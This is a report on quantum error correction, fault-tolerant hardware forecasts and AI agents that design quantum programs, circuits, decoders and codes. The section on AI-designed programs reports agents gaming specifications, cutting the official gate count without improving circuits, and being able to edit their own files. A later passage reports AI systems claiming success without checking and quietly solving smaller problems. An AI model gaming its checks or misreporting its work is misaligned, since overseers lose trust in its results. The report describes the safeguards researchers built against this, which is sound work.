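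The saving has several drawbacks. Each qubit must connect to six others, some far away on the chip, while the surface code needs only four close neighbours. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) adds that the checks need longer circuits and that decoding is generally much slower. The tenfold figure also applies to storage. Performing gates on logical qubits that share a block takes extra qubits and time, and one fault can damage several of them at once.

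Machines that can move their qubits avoid the wiring problem. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) describes storing two logical qubits in 20 data qubits on Helios. The surface code would take about 3.5 times as much space. Logical operations on the pair had about a quarter of the error rate of the same operations on unencoded qubits. It wasn't necessary to discard any runs, but discarding the least certain 0.4% of memory runs cut the measured storage error about fivefold.

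Neutral-atom designs, which also rely on movable qubits, go further. Ivezic (2026), in *Mitten Codes*, describes a code from Caltech and the company Oratomic that encodes 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, though so far only in simulation. Atoms sometimes vanish from their traps, but the machine can detect which ones are missing, and errors in known places are easier to correct. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design* (2025) estimates that detecting these losses raises the effective error threshold from 1.3% to 4.15%.

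The neutral-atom design for breaking RSA needs far fewer qubits than the superconducting one but takes months instead of days. That might be worthwhile for a superintelligence that wanted one important answer. It would be a very bad trade-off for Grover's algorithm, because slow gates already limit its usefulness.

### The distance to useful algorithms

IBM's next processor, which it plans to run without full error correction, is designed for 10,000 operations, according to Dotson (2026), in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*. Its first fault-tolerant machine, Starling, has a target of 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits (EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*). The best-studied applications need more:

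| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Starling, planned for 2029 | about 200 | 100 million |
| Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | 1,200 | 90 million Toffoli gates |
| Energy of FeMoco, 76 orbitals | 1,459 | 1 billion Toffoli gates |
| Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key | about 1,400 | 6.5 billion Toffoli gates |
| One simulation of an alpha particle in fusion fuel | 4,338 | 100 billion T gates |

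Starling could therefore run nearly enough operations for an attack on elliptic curves, but it would have only a sixth of the logical qubits.

The recent experiments give a rough idea of how many physical qubits would be needed. The surface code would need a distance of 75, or about 11,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, to get from Willow's error rate to $10^{-14}$ with $\Lambda = 2.14$. The colour code would need a distance of about 23, or some 800 physical qubits per logical qubit, to get there from Helios's rate with $\Lambda = 12$. For 1,400 logical qubits, hardware like Willow would need about 16 million physical qubits and hardware like Helios about 1.1 million, not counting the space for magic states. The Helios estimate roughly fits a statement by the physicist Robin Blume-Kohout, quoted by Rojas, that a scaled-up Helios could be useful with "less than a million physical qubits".

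Both figures assume that the error rate keeps falling at the same pace far beyond distance 7, which nobody has tested. Trapped ions would also be slow. At one millisecond per cycle, Gidney's 12-hour run would take about 500 days.

### Roadmaps and forecasts

IBM (2026) plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years and to deliver its Starling quantum computer in 2029. It has outlined a successor for 2033 or later that would run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, which would begin to meet the needs of chemistry.

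The most useful outside check is a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs. According to IBM, companies first submit a concept, then a detailed plan, and finally hardware for independent experts to test. In October 2026, Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq reached the testing stage, which Atom Computing says could bring up to $300 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the equivalent stage of an earlier programme, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*.

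DARPA estimates that at least one company will probably build a large, reliable quantum computer by 2033, but allows that none may. This estimate deserves more weight than a company's own target, because DARPA has seen the detailed plans of several competitors and isn't selling a machine.

Surveyed experts have been more cautious. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani question specialists every year for the Global Risk Institute. In 2024, 32 experts gave an average chance of 19% to 34% that within ten years a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in a day. The range reflects different ways of reading their answers. They answered before the results of 2025 and 2026 cut the estimated size of such a machine and showed error correction working much better.

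Past targets give mixed evidence. In 2018 Google announced a 72-qubit chip called Bristlecone, which people expected to run the surface code, according to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022). Google clearly demonstrated error correction below the threshold six years later, on newer chips. IBM promised in 2020 to make a chip with more than 1,000 qubits by 2023 and did so, but then concentrated on smaller chips with fewer errors. In November 2026 it cut the number of processors it plans to link in 2027 from nine to two, but made each one larger to keep the total number of qubits the same (Holwerda, 2026, *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*).

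These cases suggest that companies are better at predicting how many qubits they will make than how well the qubits will work together. A machine with a few hundred logical qubits seems plausible around 2030. One with thousands of them, running billions of operations, seems more likely in the mid-2030s or later, unless something speeds up the work.

### The argument from correlated noise

Gil Kalai thinks noise will always defeat error correction, for two reasons. He argues that noisy quantum devices are too weak computationally to produce good logical qubits, and that errors on entangled qubits will be correlated, so that many fail together. Correlated errors would undermine the threshold theorem. At distance 25, the surface code fails only if at least 13 errors occur in the wrong places, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent. But a single event that damaged 30 neighbouring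 qubits might defeat the code.

Experiments have gone against some of Kalai's predictions. He expected attempts to make good error-correcting codes to fail, but the codes on Willow and Helios improve as they get larger. Lavasani and colleagues found that check results on Helios were correlated only within a round or between neighbouring rounds. On the neutral-atom machine, the number of errors per run closely matched a model of independent errors.

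He has a stronger case on very rare failures. Google looked for them by running a repetition code of distance 29, which protects against only one kind of flip but can reach much lower error rates. The error rate stopped falling at about $10^{-10}$ per cycle because a burst of errors struck roughly 30 neighbouring qubits about once an hour. That error rate is 10,000 times the rate required to break RSA, and about 12 bursts would occur during a 12-hour run. When Google published the result, its researchers did not know the cause of the bursts.

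An earlier Google chip had an error floor of about $10^{-6}$, caused by high-energy impacts about every ten seconds. Engineers removed most of that problem by redesigning components. That fix supports the usual reply to Kalai, that correlated errors have particular physical causes that people can find and fix. It doesn't prove that every cause can be fixed, or that new ones won't appear in machines with a million qubits.

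Mikhail Dyakonov doubts that anyone could control so many continuous amplitudes, but engineers control a few thousand devices rather than each amplitude, and the checks turn small errors into whole flips. Bluvstein and colleagues tested this by rotating all the data qubits slightly at regular intervals, and found that repeated checks greatly reduced the damage. *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes* (2026) adds theoretical support, since coherent errors are systematic rotations of this kind.

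The experiments therefore make Dyakonov's objection look weak and Kalai's general prediction unlikely, though not impossible. The best remaining test of Kalai's view is whether a logical qubit can reach error rates far below $10^{-10}$, and whether hundreds can do so in the same machine.

### How much a superintelligence could shorten the wait

If noise isn't a fundamental barrier, a superintelligence could help most by reducing the size of the machine it needs. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes have already shrunk the machine needed to break RSA about twentyfold, with no change in the assumed hardware. A superintelligence might find similar reductions in days. Small hardware improvements would also help a lot. Google calculated that halving the physical error rate would make a distance-27 logical qubit about 10,000 times more reliable.

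Better analysis can make existing machines more accurate too. In the Helios experiment, the team traced unusual patterns in the checks to a mistake in how the control software tracked the qubits' phases, and fixed it without changing the hardware. A superintelligence could presumably find many such faults, and might identify the cause of Google's hourly bursts from existing data.

Making and testing new hardware would be harder to speed up. Superconducting chips have to be manufactured and then cooled in a refrigerator. IBM (2026) reports that two of its new cooling modules take just under five days to reach 4 kelvin, and the chips have to get colder still. Space for wiring also limits the size of these machines, and the same modules provide up to 12 times more of it. The US government has directed $300 million in awards at companies that make components rather than software, according to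 TechSpot's *The US government is betting $300 million*.

Suppose each new design takes three months to make and one month to cool and test, and that engineers spend two months between rounds working out what to change. Twelve rounds would take six years, or four if a superintelligence did all the thinking instantly. To save more time, it would have to get the design right in fewer rounds, test many designs at once or build faster factories. It could also favour neutral-atom machines, in which lasers and software set much of the layout, so some changes don't require a new chip.

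Proving that the machine works also takes time. At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, a logical qubit with an error rate of $10^{-14}$ per cycle would fail about once every three and a half years. A thousand running together would show a failure every day or two, but someone would have to build them all first. Until then, even a superintelligence would have to extrapolate from smaller codes to decide whether to build the full machine, and an unknown source of rare errors could make the extrapolation wrong.

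## AI systems that design quantum algorithms, circuits and decoders

The twentyfold cut in the size of the machine needed to break RSA came from intellectual work, and AI systems have begun to do some work of this kind. In the most ambitious attempt so far, which Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published on 17 November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues used teams of Gemini 4 agents to design programs for quantum computers that nobody has built.

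### Why quantum programs are hard to test

AI systems that write ordinary software improve it by running it, measuring the result and keeping the changes that help. This doesn't work for most quantum programs. No existing machine can run a program that needs a thousand logical qubits, and a classical computer can't simulate one. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, put the practical limit for simulating general circuits at roughly 40 qubits. No general shortcut exists either, because checking whether a circuit does what it should is QMA-complete.

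Some circuits, which Google calls kickmix circuits, are an exception. Their gates may rearrange 0s and 1s or change the phase of an amplitude, but they never split one input into a superposition of several. Much of the arithmetic inside Shor's algorithm can be done with such circuits. A classical computer can follow any single input through one by storing one bit per qubit and a phase. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have less than one chance in $2^{128}$ of passing tests on 10,240 random inputs.

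This makes kickmix circuits well suited to AI agents. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits for attacking elliptic curves but released their testing software, which outsiders turned into a public contest. More than 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing. According to Khattar and colleagues, the participants used AI coding agents to roughly halve the number of Toffoli gates needed to add two points on the curve.

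### Proofs in place of tests

For programs that can't be tested, Shirobokov's team required proofs that the proof checker Lean would accept. The researchers first write a specification of what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, with blanks for the agents to fill in with the program and the proofs. In the fusion problem, for example, the program must reproduce the particles' motion to within a fixed error for every physically possible state of the electrons.

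The proofs start from the condition that should hold at the end, derive what must hold before the last instruction, and repeat this step back to the first instruction. A finished proof covers every allowed input, for any number of qubits.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can have loopholes. If the task were to find the lowest energy of one molecule, a program with no gates could pass by printing the right number, which the agents had worked out some other way. The researchers therefore required one program to give the right energy for every state within 0.1 hartrees of the lowest. Some agents also exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, lowering the official count without improving the circuit, so the specification had to be changed. Agents can also edit their own files, so a separate program rechecks each proof against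 a locked copy of the specification.

Each researcher ran a separate team, which could be a single agent or a hierarchy of specialists. The teams shared a wiki of proved programs, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed approaches. Every four hours they held an online conference to criticise each other's unproved ideas. Across the three scientific simulations, 61% of the savings came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. The largest improvement in one simulation, a 34% cut, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. The percentages by source show where ideas began, but isolated teams might have found some of the same ideas later.

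### What the agents saved

For four of the five problems, Shirobokov and colleagues measured cost as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates:

| Problem | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine to 25 bits | over $1.08 \times 10^8$ | $3.7 \times 10^5$ | over 290 times |
| Alpha particle slowing down in fusion fuel | $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 11.8 times |
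| Light-driven reaction in a 47-atom molecule | $5.0 \times 10^{15}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of cytochrome P450 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.5 times |

The fifth problem was Grover search with several queries made at once. The agents' programs cut the number of query rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 when finding all of several hidden items, and up to 1.22 when finding any one of them. The number of rounds still grows like $\sqrt{N}$.

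The arcsine result, the largest number in the table, is less impressive than it looks. The earlier design dates from 2018, and a recent circuit for part of the calculation would reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three. Nearly all the improvement also came from kickmix circuits, which the agents could test. These reduced the resource count to 415,200, about 260 times below the old design. Allowing other circuits and relying on proof reduced it by a further 11%. Proof mattered much more for the three simulations, which no classical computer could test.

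### A trick based on the Pauli exclusion principle

Most of the saving in the fusion problem came from one idea. Qubitization, the simulation method described earlier, repeats a basic circuit a number of times proportional to $\lambda$, the total weight of the interactions. That weight normally has to allow for every state the qubits can represent, including physically impossible ones. For example, the qubits can represent all 218 electrons at the same point, but the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two there, with opposite spins.

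The agents' program uses a Fourier transform to describe the electrons by position instead of momentum. For each grid point close to a proton or another electron, it then sets up two branches of a superposition with equal weight. Each electron at that point multiplies the amplitude by $i$ in one branch and by $-i$ in the other, and the program averages the two:

| Electrons at the point, $n$ | One branch, $i^n$ | Other branch, $(-i)^n$ | Average | Required value, $1 - n$ |
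|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| 1 | $i$ | $-i$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| 2 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| 3 | $-i$ | $i$ | $0$ | $-2$ |

The interaction energy should be proportional to $n$, and $1 - n$ gives this apart from a constant and a change of sign, which the program can correct. The average is right for zero, one or two electrons. It is wrong for three, but the Lean proof shows that a physically possible state never has three. Because the average never exceeds 1 in size, the program counts each interaction strength once, instead of once for every electron that might be there.

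The extra steps require a lot of computation, so the program uses them only at distances below about 0.6 of the radius of a hydrogen atom, where the interaction is strong. The trick and the switch to positions together reduced $\lambda$ from 1.74 million hartrees to 136,000. The new program needs 12.8 times fewer repetitions, though each repetition uses 1.42 times as many T gates.

### How far the costs still have to fall

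Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations still need far more resources than the first fault-tolerant machines are likely to have. IBM's planned Starling computer would run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. The fusion program uses about 106 billion T gates per run, roughly 1,000 times Starling's limit. The earlier design used nearly 10,000 times the limit, so the agents reduced the gap about tenfold.

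Better programming can do less to reduce the number of qubits. Of the fusion program's 4,338 logical qubits, 3,948 store the state of the particles, so eliminating all the working space would save only 9%. Running the program on a much smaller machine would require a more compact way to represent the particles.

The cytochrome P450 program comes closest to what early hardware could run, with 333 logical qubits and 1.3 billion T gates. But classical computers can already calculate accurate energies for that model. They can't yet determine which magnetic state has the lowest energy in the real enzyme, because the model leaves out too many orbitals, and a larger model would need more resources on a quantum computer too.

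The agents also can't improve anything that the specification fixes, so human choices about what to ask for still limit the savings. To match earlier work, for example, the program for the light-driven reaction had to be correct even for impossible states, which ruled out tricks like the one based on Pauli exclusion.

### Fitting circuits to a machine

AI had already optimised smaller circuits. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum treated the removal of T gates as a game and learned to play it by trial and error. Newer systems use language-model agents that write and revise programs. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, set them three tasks:

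- **Representing electrons on qubits.** For a grid of 225 sites, the agents cut a standard measure of the cost by 37% compared with the usual method.
- **Arranging operations on a chip.** On a grid of 64 qubits, where only neighbours can interact, they needed 73% fewer swaps between qubits than a standard design.
- **Building a given operation from simple gates.** With eight qubits, they used up to 66% fewer CNOT gates than standard methods.

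The agents' results are somewhat less impressive than the comparisons suggest. On the 225-site grid, their result was only 11% better than the best standard method's. In the chip task, a simple rule had beaten the published design before any agent took part. CNOT gates and swaps are also relatively easy to protect on error-corrected machines, so these savings matter most on hardware without full error correction.

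Crichigno and Flammia put unusual effort into the program that scored the agents. A researcher and an AI agent built the program together, and before the search began it had to solve a known case, reject deliberately broken answers and reproduce published results. One early version would have accepted circuits that skipped their final clean-up and given them half the correct score. An agent searching for low scores might well have found that mistake.

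Agents need such supervision when they do quantum research. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, asked several AI systems to reproduce results from 59 published papers. The best system succeeded on about 93% of the papers and the worst on 19%. Common failures included claiming success without comparing the result with the paper, and solving a smaller problem without saying so. The team also found problems in the human work, in 18 of the 60 papers it first examined.

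### Decoders that keep up with the hardware

Many different errors give the same check results, so a decoder only has to decide whether the errors' combined effect has changed the logical qubit, not exactly which errors occurred. It has about 1 microsecond per cycle to do this for superconducting qubits and 1 millisecond for neutral atoms, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025).

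A decoder that falls behind soon becomes useless, because the computer often has to wait for its output before finishing a T gate. Suppose the decoder takes two milliseconds to process each millisecond of measurement results. If one millisecond of results is waiting, two more milliseconds of results arrive while the decoder processes it. The wait doubles at each such gate and reaches about 17 minutes after 20 gates.

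Google DeepMind's first AlphaQubit, a neural network from 2024, was accurate but slow. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* reports that AlphaQubit achieved a $\Lambda$ of 2.18 on Google's surface code, compared with 2.04 for a standard decoder, but took about 24 microseconds per cycle. A fast version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than 1 microsecond per cycle for surface codes up to distance 11 and colour codes up to distance 9. At distance 11, its logical error rate is about twice that of the full version.

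Breaking RSA would take a code distance of about 25. The full AlphaQubit 2 can decode at that distance in under 100 microseconds per cycle, which is fast enough for computers built from atoms or ions but not for superconducting chips. A decoder that keeps pace with the cycles can also still return each result late. The fast version returns its results within 500 microseconds, but a delay close to that would make some T gates much slower than the 27.5 microseconds assumed earlier.

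Neural decoders have also improved error correction on denser codes. In *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) simulated IBM's gross code and reached logical error rates up to about 17 times lower than existing practical decoders. On the surface code, their decoder reached an error rate of $10^{-9}$ at distance 15, while a standard one needed distance 19. This reduces the number of physical qubits needed by about 40% with no change to the hardware. Decoding takes about 40 microseconds per cycle, which is again too slow for superconducting chips.

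Standard matching decoders are proven to correct every sufficiently small set of errors, but a neural decoder might consistently fail to correct a few of these sets. Gu and colleagues saw no sign of this down to error rates of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. Breaking RSA requires an error rate of around $10^{-14}$, where such failures could still matter.

The neural decoder in *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched the accuracy of the best conventional decoders and ran 10 to 100 times faster on a code that packs 580 logical qubits into 1,152 data qubits. It makes a quick first guess and spends more time only when that guess doesn't explain all the check results. In a simulation with simplified noise, it took about 1.5 milliseconds per cycle, close to what a quantum computer that uses atoms as qubits would need.

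Experiments on real hardware are smaller. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a neural network that corrected errors in a distance-3 code on a superconducting chip while the chip was running. The network took 124 nanoseconds, and the whole loop from measurement to correction took 550. In December, Quantinuum announced that graphics processors had decoded errors on Helios fast enough to guide a computation through seven decisions. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) reports that decoding cut the error per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719% in a separate test.

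Slower quantum computers may not need special chips for decoding. Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026), in *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, tested a decoder on programs designed for trapped ions, with up to 408 logical qubits and a million T gates. Running the decoder on one ordinary processor lengthened the computation by less than 12%.

### Codes found by language models

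AI can search for new error-correcting codes fairly easily, because a classical computer can simulate the Clifford gates that the codes' checks use. *OmniQEC* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose codes, discard weak ones with quick tests and simulate the rest in detail. Under limits of 98 and 240 physical qubits, the system's codes outperformed two standard codes, the larger being the gross code. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) and *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes* (2026) describe similar searches.

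An error-correcting code that does well in simulation still has to suit a real machine. Hard-to-implement logical gates or long connections between qubits could cancel the saving.

### Three kinds of contribution

AI could contribute to quantum computing in three ways that differ greatly in importance. It could reduce the resources a known method needs by a constant factor. It could find a new algorithm within a known family, applying established techniques to a task they didn't cover before. Or it could find a new kind of speedup, with a very large gain that comes from exploiting structure no earlier quantum algorithm used.

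| Contribution | Results from AI |
|---|---|
| Constant-factor saving | Google's five programs, smaller circuits, better decoders and codes |
| New algorithm within a known family | Sign-embedding algorithms |
| New kind of speedup | Possibly Anthropic's lattice algorithm |

Sign-embedding algorithms work with matrices. The sign of a matrix has the same special directions as the original, but every positive scaling factor becomes 1 and every negative one becomes −1. For example:

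$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 9 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{sign}(M) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scaling factors of $M$ are 3 and −3, so taking the sign of $M$ divides it by 3, which leaves 3, the square root of 9, in the top right corner. Replacing the 9 with a large matrix and the 1 with an identity matrix gives the square root of the large matrix in the same way. A quantum computer can approximate the sign with a sum of fractions, each of which requires inverting a matrix, the kind of task HHL addresses.

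Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery*, describe how people and AI shared this work. A researcher had the initial idea that fractions might be useful in quantum algorithms, and chose the sign function from many options that AI helped generate. An AI system called AIM then connected a known formula to a wider group of matrix problems and drafted theorems and proofs. The researchers rejected one approximation because it depended on a hidden condition, and they improved a wasteful analysis. Some of them had also built AIM, but they credit people with the decisive judgments.

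Anthropic's lattice algorithm comes closest to a new kind of speedup, because it gives a superpolynomial gain, at fixed rank, on a problem where specialists had found none. It belongs in that group if its method uses a new kind of structure rather than extending earlier work on hidden patterns. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture fits none of the groups, because it limits speedups rather than providing one.

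Constant-factor savings probably dominate partly because they are easy to score. An agent can see that 4,000 gates are better than 5,000, but an attempt at a new kind of speedup may show no measurable progress until it succeeds. Google's Lean library partly addresses this by scoring programs for some problems on how fast their resource use grows with problem size, with the constant factor used only to break ties. This scoring couldn't lead to better scaling for blind search, where $\sqrt{N}$ is already optimal, but it might for problems whose limits are unknown.

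Convincing evidence of a new kind of speedup would start with a machine-checked proof that the algorithm works and runs in polynomial time. The checks that Zuo and colleagues built into QuantumMind would also help, because they test whether a proposal solves the original task, has realistic access to the input, produces the required output and states every promise it relies on. Without them, a proposal could hide the hard part inside a black box and count it as a single step. Experts would also have to show that the algorithm wasn't period finding or quantum simulation in another form.

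Evidence is also needed that classical computers can't do as well. A proof in the query model would help, but for most practical problems the best available test would be a determined search for a classical algorithm that matches the quantum one. An AI that can discover a new quantum algorithm would be a good candidate to run that search, and it should get at least as much computing time as it had to find the quantum algorithm.
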